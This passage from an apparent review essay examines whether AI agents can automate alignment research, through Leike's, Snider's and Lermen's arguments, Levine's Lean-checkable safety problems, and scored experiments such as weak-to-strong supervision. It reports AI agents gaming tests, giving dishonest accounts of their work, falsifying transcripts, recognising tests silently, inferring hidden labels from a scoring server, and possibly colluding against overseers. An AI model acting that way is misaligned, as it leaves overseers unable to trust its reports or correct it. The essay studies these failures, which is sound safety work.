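Newer models have also improved on some tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published evaluation, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), also using Anthropic's figures, reports that Fable 5 summarized its coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 gave misleading reports in three quarters of its incomplete file reviews. The tests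 differ, but a developer who had relied on the 4.6% figure to predict Fable 5's honesty about file reviews would have been badly wrong.

A developer can easily detect this kind of false report, because the transcript shows which files the agent opened. In *Truthgate* (2026), a study of Claude models on impossible coding tasks, the models mentioned none of their 52 cheats unless the researchers asked for a final report. But asking isn't always enough, since Smyth and colleagues had asked their agents to describe the scope of their reviews. Agents may also tamper with the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents, expecting a grader to read their transcripts, tried ways to falsify them. Even an accurate transcript cannot show that an agent chose the right experiment.

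### Leike's optimism

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike argues that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", for two main reasons. First, Anthropic's models improved greatly during 2025 on automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Second, Claude had taken over much of the alignment team's daily work, including writing almost all the research code and doing most of the transcript reading.

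Leike acknowledges the main weakness. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, and *Alignment is not solved* reports that they "haven't really made much progress". Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they had reliable labels for do not benefit from reasoning. Cooper and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Leike proposes training models on examples of good research taste, letting them try many ideas and filter the findings, and having them replicate the most interesting results many times. He adds that his team spends very little of its time on decisions based on taste.

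This plan depends on the filter's false-accept rate, which nobody has measured. Replication may not help much, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas independent human groups make different ones, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. Taste also matters, even though it takes little time. Kirgis and colleagues' agents spent days on competent experiments, but a few poor decisions about which data to use and when to drop a hypothesis ruined both papers.

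Leike also expects people to be able to read and understand what an automated researcher of roughly human ability is doing. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much they would have to read. Ten thousand agents that each write 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second would produce about 10<sup>12</sup> tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 10<sup>8</sup> words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth as much.

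Lean has checked the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody has to read all of it. No similar checker exists for the fuzzy parts of alignment research, so readers would depend on summaries, and Smyth and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust those summaries.

The evidence therefore supports Leike on engineering and scored experiments, but not yet on fuzzy research. Model behaviour has also improved less steadily than his 2025 audits suggested. METR's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol came five months after his essay, and Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

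### Snider's argument from the Riemann proof

Three days after the Riemann proof was announced, Snider (2026) argued in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* against treating the proof as a bad sign for safety. He agrees that AI may soon transform AI research, but thinks it is lucky that superhuman research arrived before AI systems could act with broad autonomy in the world. Some alignment researchers had expected a "sharp left turn", in which a model's abilities generalise very far and its alignment does not. Snider thinks this did not happen, since people can leave Claude to work unsupervised on a computer for weeks. He suggests that a model that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also work through the billions of features inside a neural network.

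Random Developer, a LessWrong user, replied that the good news depends on whether automated researchers have anything to find. They argued that the proof is excellent news if robust alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but that if alignment is much harder, or impossible, the same model could speed up the development of more capable AI long before it made lasting progress on alignment. They admitted that this worry rested on intuition. Another reader asked how "broad real-world autonomy", which Snider had not defined, differed from research.

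Snider's comparison leaves out Lean's part in the proof. Because Lean checked every step, the model could not finish by skipping the tedious parts. No comparable program can reject a wrong explanation of what a feature in a neural network does. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, where no program stopped agents from skipping work, they skipped it in most runs. Those agents ran on other models, so the model behind the Riemann proof might not do the same. To support his conclusion, Snider would need a long alignment project in which the model persisted without a checker and experts confirmed the result. The Riemann proof does show that a model can sustain a very long effort, which automated alignment research will probably require.

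### Lermen's argument that capabilities will benefit more

Lermen argues that automation will speed up AI capability research much more than AI safety research. Capability research often has scores that an agent can try to raise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best published score rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Most of alignment has no such score, because researchers struggle even to define properties such as corrigibility, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it.

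Alignment scores can also mislead because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity showed signs of recognising a test in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. A model that recognises an honesty test can pass by being honest only during the test. Recognising a mathematics test doesn't help in the same way, because the model still has to produce a proof.

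Lermen goes too far in claiming that models cannot fake high performance on capability tests. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. Capability and alignment research also don't divide neatly into crisp and fuzzy work. Some alignment questions have scores, and some capability questions, such as which new approach is worth a year of work, do not. But Leike himself wrote on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate, which supports Lermen's view of where most of the difficulty lies.

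Establishing the asymmetry would require measuring how much AI speeds up comparable projects of both kinds. Kirgis and colleagues' two projects are too few for this, and the one closer to alignment, on personas, received the higher grade. Lermen does show that today's training methods are easier to apply to capabilities than to alignment. That could matter a great deal even if models are equally able at both, because developers can keep training on whatever they can score.

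## Alignment questions rewritten as theorems to prove

The most direct way to act on the optimists' reply is to state alignment questions as theorems, so that AI systems can attempt them and Lean can check the answers. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine states eight questions this way and invites other mathematicians to work on them. The paper accompanies a public repository, also called Math for AI Safety (MAIS), which holds many more problems.

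### How AI models drafted the list

One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems. Levine then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each problem was open, well-posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed went into the repository, which opened with more than 100 pages in eight research agendas.

While auditing the problem that became MAIS-01, Sol found a gap that people had missed in the proof of a theorem Andrew Critch published in a logic journal in 2019, and it proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July. A mathematician can confirm a gap in a proof, but relevance to safety is a fuzzy judgement, and Levine does not report how often people agreed with Sol about relevance.

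The paper groups its problems by mathematical field, so that a logician or a geometer can start in familiar language.

| Problem | Field | Question in brief |
|---|---|---|
| MAIS-01 | Logic and game theory | How long are the proofs that let two programs cooperate? |
| MAIS-02 | Probability and causality | How many experiments reveal an agent's model of the world? |
| MAIS-03 | Algebra | When does a common tool for finding a network's concepts find the true ones? |
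| MAIS-04 | Algebra | How much performance must a small network lose to keep its concepts easy to separate? |
| MAIS-05 | Algebra | Which of several possible algorithms will a network learn for multiplying in a group? |
| MAIS-06 | Analysis and geometry | Do the geometrically simplest solutions to an addition task all use one readable algorithm? |
| MAIS-07 | Analysis and geometry | As a network learns in stages, does a suitable measure of its complexity rise at each stage? |
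| MAIS-08 | Analysis and geometry | How often does a network trained to reach a coin learn to move right instead? |

MAIS-08 shows how much a question can narrow when it is restated as a theorem. It comes from a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. The agent learned to move right, and kept doing so when researchers put the coin elsewhere. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and the agent to a two-layer network, and moves the coin in a small fraction of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability that the trained network still moves right when the coin is on the left. Mathematicians know the answer for linear policies, which are the simplest, but not for a network with even two hidden neurons, and developers would like to know it for models with billions of parameters.

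### Solutions and verdicts

Levine invites readers to submit solutions, corrections and new problems to the repository. Mario Brčić maintains a separate collection, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which contains Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and verdicts on submitted solutions to MAIS problems. Together, the two sites could give alignment questions permanent numbers and reliable statuses, as Bloom's site does for the Erdős problems.

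Levine's paper does not report how many problems anyone has attempted, solved, withdrawn or found defective. It also doesn't report how many of Fable's problems failed the audit. So the paper gives no hit rate to compare with the 9% from OpenAI's October campaign in mathematics.

The format is nevertheless a clear improvement on what came before. In *contributing to an open problems list* (July 2025), Kumar asked a mailing list for alignment problems to present at ODYSSEY, a theory conference. He said that "submission" was a strong word and that people could just reply with their thoughts.

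### MAIS-01: two programs that read each other

The first problem starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 0.

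The game is different if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies get 2 points each, and no other program can exploit them, but CliqueBot would defect against an equally cooperative program that had one extra space in its code.

FairBot is less strict. It cooperates if it can prove, from the usual axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. The outcome between two FairBots isn't obvious at first, because each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. In 2014 a group that included Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky proved that two FairBots cooperate.

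The proof uses a 1955 theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If □P means "P has a proof", Löb's theorem says that whenever □P → P is provable from the axioms, so is P. Here, P is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If P had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate itself, so P would be true. This reasoning follows from the code of the two programs and can be carried out from the axioms, so □P → P is provable. By Löb's theorem, P is provable too, so the proof that each FairBot searches for exists.

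Löb's theorem sounds too good to be true, but its proof is short:

1. Gödel's methods allow a sentence to refer to itself, so construct a sentence Q that is equivalent to "if Q has a proof, then P".
2. Suppose Q has a proof. Then "if Q has a proof, then P" has one as well. The axioms can also verify the proof of Q, so "Q has a proof" is provable too. Combining these gives a proof of P. So □Q → □P.
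3. The theorem assumes □P → P. With step 2, this gives □Q → P.
4. But □Q → P is equivalent to Q, so this is a proof of Q.
5. The axioms can verify that proof, which gives □Q, and step 3 then gives P.

The original FairBot may search forever for a proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studied a version that stops after checking all proofs of at most k symbols. Two copies of this version cooperate if k is large enough. MAIS-01 is about how large k must be.

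The general problem is to determine how much longer the shortest proof of P can be than the proof of □P → P. Steps 2 and 5 add much of the length because the system has to write out a verification of one proof inside another. A more specific problem is to find an explicit number, for one chosen proof system, above which two copies of the bounded FairBot cooperate. Levine also suggests programming a proof search in a weak system as a warm-up and tabulating the smallest k at which two particular programs cooperate.

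The explicit number does well on the tests applied earlier to ten backlog entries. Once a solver has chosen a proof system and a way of coding sentences as numbers, two readers would agree on what the question means, Lean could check the answer, and nobody would have to solve another problem first. It is harder to show that the number is important for alignment.

### What machine-checked proofs have added

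*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an answer. The paper builds a complete proof system in Lean and proves that two copies of the bounded FairBot, there called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperate for every sufficiently large k. The proof shows that a threshold exists but does not compute it, so the explicit form of MAIS-01 remains open.

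Earlier work had assumed that verifying a proof inside the system takes a proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a bound that grows as the sixteenth power of the original proof's length, so doubling that length could multiply the bound by 65,536. The cooperation result still holds because its argument only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with k.

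The same work settled questions from an older list of open problems about programs of this kind, which Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) had collected in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. One of their own results shows why intuition is a poor guide here. For large k, two copies of CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. If a proof of defection existed, both would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

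One open problem was what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Swapping the two words throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the programs must play opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because it would first need a proof that the defector cooperates, which is false. DupocBot therefore defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

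The argument depends on a choice of axioms. Duclaux and colleagues represent the two actions by the numbers 0 and 1 but deliberately don't specify which number stands for which action, which makes the exchange possible. Critch, Dennis and Russell had not fixed a particular proof system, so the new theorem answers their question for one system that satisfies the symmetry.

Duclaux and colleagues settled a second problem, answered a third by constructing the required program, and reduced a fourth to questions about the length of consistency proofs. They also refuted an example in the 2022 paper. AI agents built on Claude models wrote most of the Lean code, about 159,000 lines in two months, while people designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure. Readers who trust Lean and the logic library the code builds on need to examine only ten basic definitions.

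These are among the clearest cases in 2026 of AI systems proving theorems with an alignment motive. People chose the questions, as in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), where AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, and the human author checked the main definitions.

### What an explicit threshold would leave open

Suppose someone proved that two copies of the bounded FairBot cooperate whenever k is at least 1,000. That would settle how long a proof the programs need, but not whether they could find it. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10<sup>1000</sup> strings of that length, far too many to search one by one. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues never ran their proof-searching programs and instead proved what the programs would do. A practical agent would need a good theorem prover or would have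 to be given the proof.

A larger gap separates FairBot from a language model. FairBot's code is a few lines long, and a logician can follow how it determines FairBot's behaviour. Nobody can currently prove from a language model's billions of weights that it will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues hope that interpretability will identify parts of a model's computation that other agents could reason about, but this would give those agents evidence rather than the proof that FairBot requires.

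Real AI agents also seem to cooperate without such proofs. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the website Hugging Face, and some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. MAIS-01 cannot explain this, since those agents were not searching for proofs about each other's code.

The code an agent reads may not be the code the other agent runs. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change its action without changing what the other sees, reading the other's code gives no advantage, and the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game. They compare this with testing an AI system that can tell tests from real use.

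They also simulated eight simple programs with partial knowledge of each other. Each program received a signal that removed some fraction of its uncertainty about which program it was facing, and cooperated only if it was confident enough that the other deserved it. In one setting, which required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Such a sharp threshold would help designers if it held for real models, but results from eight hand-written programs give little reason to expect the same number, or even the same sharpness.

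Whether cooperation is good depends on who is cooperating. Levine introduces FairBot in a discussion of AI systems that produce good outcomes for humanity, and warns that the same transparency could let AI agents collude against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues mainly have collusion in mind. Some safety methods have one AI system check or argue against another, and two systems that cooperate too well could agree not to report each other. A developer might therefore want a high threshold in one application and a low one in another, though the theorem would be the same in both.

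### MAIS-02: inferring what an agent believes

MAIS-02 is closer to something developers would like to do with real models. It builds on a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions across many altered versions of its environment, an observer can work out the agent's causal model of that environment from its choices.

Levine explains the method with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. Treatment B cures half of all patients. Treatment A cures 20% of patients without a hidden condition and an unknown share x of those with it. An experimenter gradually raises the probability of the condition and records when the agent switches from B to A. If it switches at 50%, it must estimate that the two cure rates are equal there, so 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5x = 0.5 and the agent's estimate of x is 0.8. If it switches only at 75%,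 the same calculation gives 0.6. Repeating this for other variables recovers the rest of the agent's model.

The theorem assumes that the observer can query the agent's exact policy as often as necessary. In MAIS-02, each experiment shows only one action, which may be partly random. The problem is to determine how many experiments the observer needs for a given accuracy, and how that number grows as the agent's decisions get worse. Levine suggests starting with two-variable environments, where a solver can calculate exactly which models fit the observed behaviour.

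Both problems could produce a theorem that Lean can check, but they idealise different things. MAIS-01 assumes an unrealistic kind of agent. MAIS-02 allows any agent that performs well enough, however it works inside, but makes the strong assumptions that the observer already knows the agent's goal and that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score.

For alignment, the more serious assumption is that the agent's goal is known. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination for a pizza. An observer who knows that the drone's goal is to deliver pizza can infer that its map is wrong. An observer who doesn't know the goal could also explain the flight by an accurate map and a goal of causing an accident. Levine notes that without further assumptions, it is impossible even in principle to recover both goal and model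 from behaviour alone. The theorem also covers only agents that perform well in all the experiments, which excludes an agent that deliberately chooses badly during them.

A full solution to MAIS-02 could still help when people have reason to trust a system's goals but its beliefs may be wrong, though it would not detect a concealed goal.

### Other theorem programmes and formal bounties

Researchers have already tried to prove things about alignment methods. Irving (2023) used Lean to formalise a theorem about debate between AI systems. He called the theorem fairly simple and the underlying paper "just a baby step", but the Lean version gave later researchers a basic setting in which to formalise stronger results.

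The UK AI Security Institute asks for more such work through The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million that also supported Duclaux and colleagues. In its call for research in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, the institute argues that high assurance will need formal guarantees as well as experiments. It hopes for advances like the concept of entropy, which made information theory far more tractable. Entropy was a new definition, so the institute is asking complexity theorists for concepts as well as proofs.

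The British government research agency ARIA is funding open-source tools, described in its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, that fleets of AI agents could use to produce formally verified work very quickly. One of the thesis's guiding questions is how to extend the range of systems for which people can express "safety-relevant specifications".

Formal bounties would use the same tools to reward proofs of individual theorems. A sponsor writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean, leaves the proof blank and offers a reward. Anyone, including an AI system, can submit a proof, and a program checks whether it earns the reward. *SafeVerify*, which compares submitted Lean code with its specification and guards against known ways of cheating, already checks submissions for a marketplace of theorem bounties.

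One mathematician has proposed restating AI safety questions as theorems and asked for between $7,000 and $30,000 to do it. The proposal had attracted no funding bids when he described it. He would write the definitions and statements himself, because he has seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. AI systems would produce most of the proofs, and he would add small lemmas to test whether the definitions behave as expected. If time allowed, he would also test how well people can spot a deliberately misleading formal statement, which would give sponsors a first estimate of their risk of being misled this way.

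When a sponsor offers a bounty for proving a theorem, mistakes in the theorem's statement can cost the sponsor money. For example, if a definition accidentally makes the theorem trivial, the first person to notice can collect the bounty for a proof that teaches the sponsor nothing.

### Are proofs the bottleneck?

That proposal's author concedes that the field currently needs good definitions and conjectures more than proofs. He thinks most of the difficulty is in turning philosophical questions into mathematical ones. This is a milder version of the view that nobody can yet state alignment's central questions.

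Recent history is some evidence for the objection. In a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one participant wrote that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. AI systems have since gone well beyond that level, proving the Riemann hypothesis among other results, but the safety applications described here amount to a few theorems about small programs. The strongest provers are only months old, so this comparison may look different in a year. Another reason for the delay, according to *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that investment in Lean does not lead to AI security gains by default, so somebody has to apply the provers to safety problems.

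Levine's experience is evidence against a shortage of conjectures, because Fable wrote 200 pages of problems in a night. Good conjectures may still be scarce, but nobody has published a comparison of Fable's problems with ones that alignment researchers chose themselves.

Problems on a list can also require new definitions. MAIS-07 concerns simple networks whose training error falls in sudden steps, with long plateaus between. An existing measure of complexity applies only where training has reached a minimum, and a plateau is not a minimum. The solver must first propose a version of the measure that makes sense on a plateau, then prove or refute that it rises from each plateau to the next. Lean could check the proof or refutation. But Levine asks for "the right local invariant", so experts would have to decide whether the proposed definition is natural or merely convenient. This is the same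 kind of judgement as deciding what "deceptive" means, though smaller and more tractable.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's attempt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to pose alignment as mathematics about a decade before Levine. That work produced FairBot, Critch's bounded version of it, and logical induction, the theory of uncertain mathematical beliefs described earlier. Critch wrote his 2016 list because he kept meeting logicians and computer scientists who wanted to know how they could contribute. He went straight to the problems "rather than justify the relevance of these problems to AI control".

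Levine and Duclaux and colleagues still build on the theorems, and the gap that Sol found required correcting a hypothesis without abandoning the idea. But none of the theorems became a method for training or testing the models that companies now deploy. In early 2024 the institute announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research.

This outcome has two possible explanations, with different implications for Levine's list. The institute may have had too few people to prove what it needed. The gap in Critch's published proof went uncorrected for seven years, which suggests that few people were checking even the best-known results. AI provers remove much of that constraint. Alternatively, the institute's idealised agents may have been the wrong objects to study, because modern AI came from training large neural networks, not from writing programs that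 reason by proof. In that case, faster proving would have produced more theorems about those agents.

Levine's list partly addresses the second worry, because six of its eight problems concern neural networks, though very small ones. The other two, MAIS-01 and MAIS-02, are about agents in general and are the closest to the institute's old programme.

### Proofs that rest on a wrong definition of safety

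A Lean statement can fail to match what its author meant. Even when it matches exactly, the author may be wrong about what safety requires.

Duclaux and colleagues define an unexploitable program as one that never cooperates while its opponent defects, and they prove that DupocBot has this property. The definition captures what they intended, but two AI systems could satisfy it while agreeing to hide each other's misconduct from a human overseer, because the overseer is not a player in the game. The theorem is correct, but a developer would be wrong to read "provably unexploitable" as "safe to deploy".

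Levine describes the same problem in ordinary software. Suppose a company wants a content recommender that benefits its users, and measures benefit by how long they stay on the platform. Content that makes people angry or anxious may keep them there longer. Even if an engineer proved that the recommender maximises time on the platform, the proof would not protect users from this harm, because it comes from how the company defined benefit.

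Trying to prove a theorem sometimes exposes a bad definition. Critch, Dennis and Russell found that a program designed to cooperate unless it can prove that its opponent will defect ends up defecting against its own copy. Anyone designing an institution on that principle would want to know this first. Proving easy test lemmas, or checking whether several independent definitions agree, could give similar warnings. These methods find definitions with surprising consequences inside the mathematical model, but they are much less likely to reveal that the model has left out the overseer.

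Levine relies partly on experience to correct the definition a developer starts from. In his account, developers revise it when their AI system fails after deployment. This works for his main example, a tool for proving inequalities, because a mathematician who gets a weaker theorem than intended can complain and wait for the next version. But when a system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer wants a proof in order to avoid having to learn from that kind of failure.

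## Alignment questions rewritten as scored experiments

Many alignment questions are about what large trained models do, and nobody can yet state them as theorems. Researchers can still turn some of them into experiments with a score, usually in four steps:

1. Choose a proxy for the property they care about.
2. Build a setting in which they know the right answer.
3. Hide the answer from whoever is trying to find it.
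4. Measure how close each attempt comes.

AI agents can then make hundreds of attempts without anyone reading them all. The score checks these attempts somewhat as Lean checks a proof, but it gives a weaker guarantee, because a method can score well on a proxy without having the property the proxy stands for.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

One entry in Anthropic's backlog is to get good performance from a strong model supervised by a weaker one. It stands in for a problem people may soon face, which is how to train AI systems on tasks where the systems' knowledge exceeds that of their supervisors. A direct experiment on that problem would have no answer key, because nobody could say which answers were right.

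In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model takes the place of human supervisors. This weak teacher labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model, the strong student, trains on those labels. If the student only imitates its teacher, it learns the mistakes too. Researchers hope it will instead learn the task the teacher was attempting and get right some of the examples the teacher got wrong. They can check this by comparing the student's answers with the true labels.

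The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy that the same strong model reaches when it trains on the true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. The gap between teacher and ceiling has to be fairly large for the score to be useful. A one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is two points.

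### Nine agents and $18,000

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which they called automated alignment researchers (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student about four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, where it could propose methods, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. They never received the true labels for training or testing. To score a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR.

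Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. In the example above, the researchers' best student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' best student 79.4%.

The two efforts were not equal. The researchers put in about 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days, and adjusted existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they chose methods by their scores on the test itself, which tends to inflate the best score. But such inflation is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

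Most of the agents' ideas were simple. One method, which scored 0.78, used the teacher's confidence and the strong model's own initial prediction to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, then trained the student on corrected labels. Another, which scored 0.75, trained the student only on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the patterns in the strong model's internal representation of the data. Wen and colleagues found the second idea rather alien, but understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them much less time than coming up with the methods would have.

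The agents needed some help choosing research directions. In the successful run, each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas, and their best score was almost three times the human baseline instead of more than four times, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow of proposing, planning and coding also made them perform worse, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had run small tests of whether an idea was plausible.

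### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also raised the PGR in ways unrelated to weak supervision. On a mathematics version of the task, where the student had to judge whether an answer was right, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. It told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On a coding version, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge to find out whether they worked.

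The agents' cleverest trick was to work out hidden labels from the score. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the gap is 20 points. If an agent changes its answer to one question and resubmits, its accuracy changes by 0.1 points and its PGR by 0.005. If the PGR goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. The agents recovered the answers to the five questions they were least sure of this way. They also trained the same method many times with different random starting points, kept the model that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next one.

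None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, although they had worked hard to remove shortcuts from the data. When they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating. People therefore still had to inspect how the agents got their scores, which Lean's users mostly don't need to do.

### New tasks and a production model

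Wen and colleagues tested whether the methods generalized beyond one dataset by applying two that had worked on chat preferences to mathematics and coding. They allowed changes only to the methods' settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it roughly doubled the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. That method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

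The mathematics result is the best evidence that the agents' method is general, because they had not developed it on that task. But all three tasks used the same pair of small models.

Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's production training system to try the method that corrects the teacher's labels on Claude Sonnet 4. This method had scored a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the range of chance. It failed because the large model's initial judgments about which reply was better were too weak to correct the labels. The team had elicited those judgments in only one simple way and suspects that a better way exists. Nobody has yet shown that the agents' work is useful at that scale, though one failed trial of one method doesn't settle the question.

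### Ten failures instead of one

A follow-up study dealt with several of these weaknesses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent worked on one failure at a time, trying to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It never saw the test questions and did not know that another benchmark would be used for the final check.

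The score resembles PGR. If a model starts at 0.4 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, and training raises its score to 0.7, training has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the fractions from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. An agent that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so it can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

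The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the hidden benchmark. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger too, and mostly reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor. These results are considerably better evidence than high scores on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing for.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on each one the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had at most eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, so a proposal that missed one benchmark scored zero, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging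 the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

In the last experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimising against that audit, so the 65% is probably an overestimate, but it needed only about 2,400 training examples. The result makes it less likely that the failed trial on Sonnet 4 reflects a general barrier to using agents on production models.

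All ten failures already had public benchmarks or could easily be audited. Someone would still have to judge what ten good scores imply about the safety of the whole model, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about that step.

### Planting a behaviour for auditors to find

For some questions, it is hard to tell whether a model has a problem at all, as with the UK AI Security Institute's proposed statistic for concealed goals. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a hidden behaviour, giving it to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and comparing the auditor's report with what they trained.

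In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether four teams of auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams discovered the objective, using tools that included interpretability methods and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. An experiment like this gives a clear result for each team, and other researchers can reuse the model to compare auditing methods.

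Scored experiments also make methods easier to develop. Anthropic has since introduced "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. Researchers can mark these reports right or wrong because they chose the behaviours.

A benchmark of this kind should include some models with nothing planted in them. Otherwise auditors know there is always something to find, and a method that flags every model will look excellent. Developers who audit a new model don't know whether it has a hidden objective, so they also need a method whose negative results they can trust.

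Experimenters can hide an answer without planting one, by asking for predictions before they publish their results. A group that included the LessWrong user megasilverfist fine-tuned models to have more or less of each of 24 tendencies, and measured how each change affected the others. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to predict part of the results. The score was a rank correlation, which is 0 if the predicted order of the effects is unrelated to the real one and 1 if the two orders match. The organisers put the highest achievable score at about 0.85.

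An entry called Quine left 672 predictions blank. The organiser had meant a blank to count as a prediction of no effect, but the scoring program ignored blanks. Quine scored 0.36 and came first of 16 entries under the program's rule, but it scored 0.28 and came fifth under the intended rule. So a scored experiment can have the same fault as a badly formalised theorem, in that the program correctly checks something other than what was intended.

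### Understanding a network well enough to predict it

Even "mechanistic understanding" can be scored. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on theoretical approaches to alignment, proposes a numerical test. An explanation of a network should let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples.

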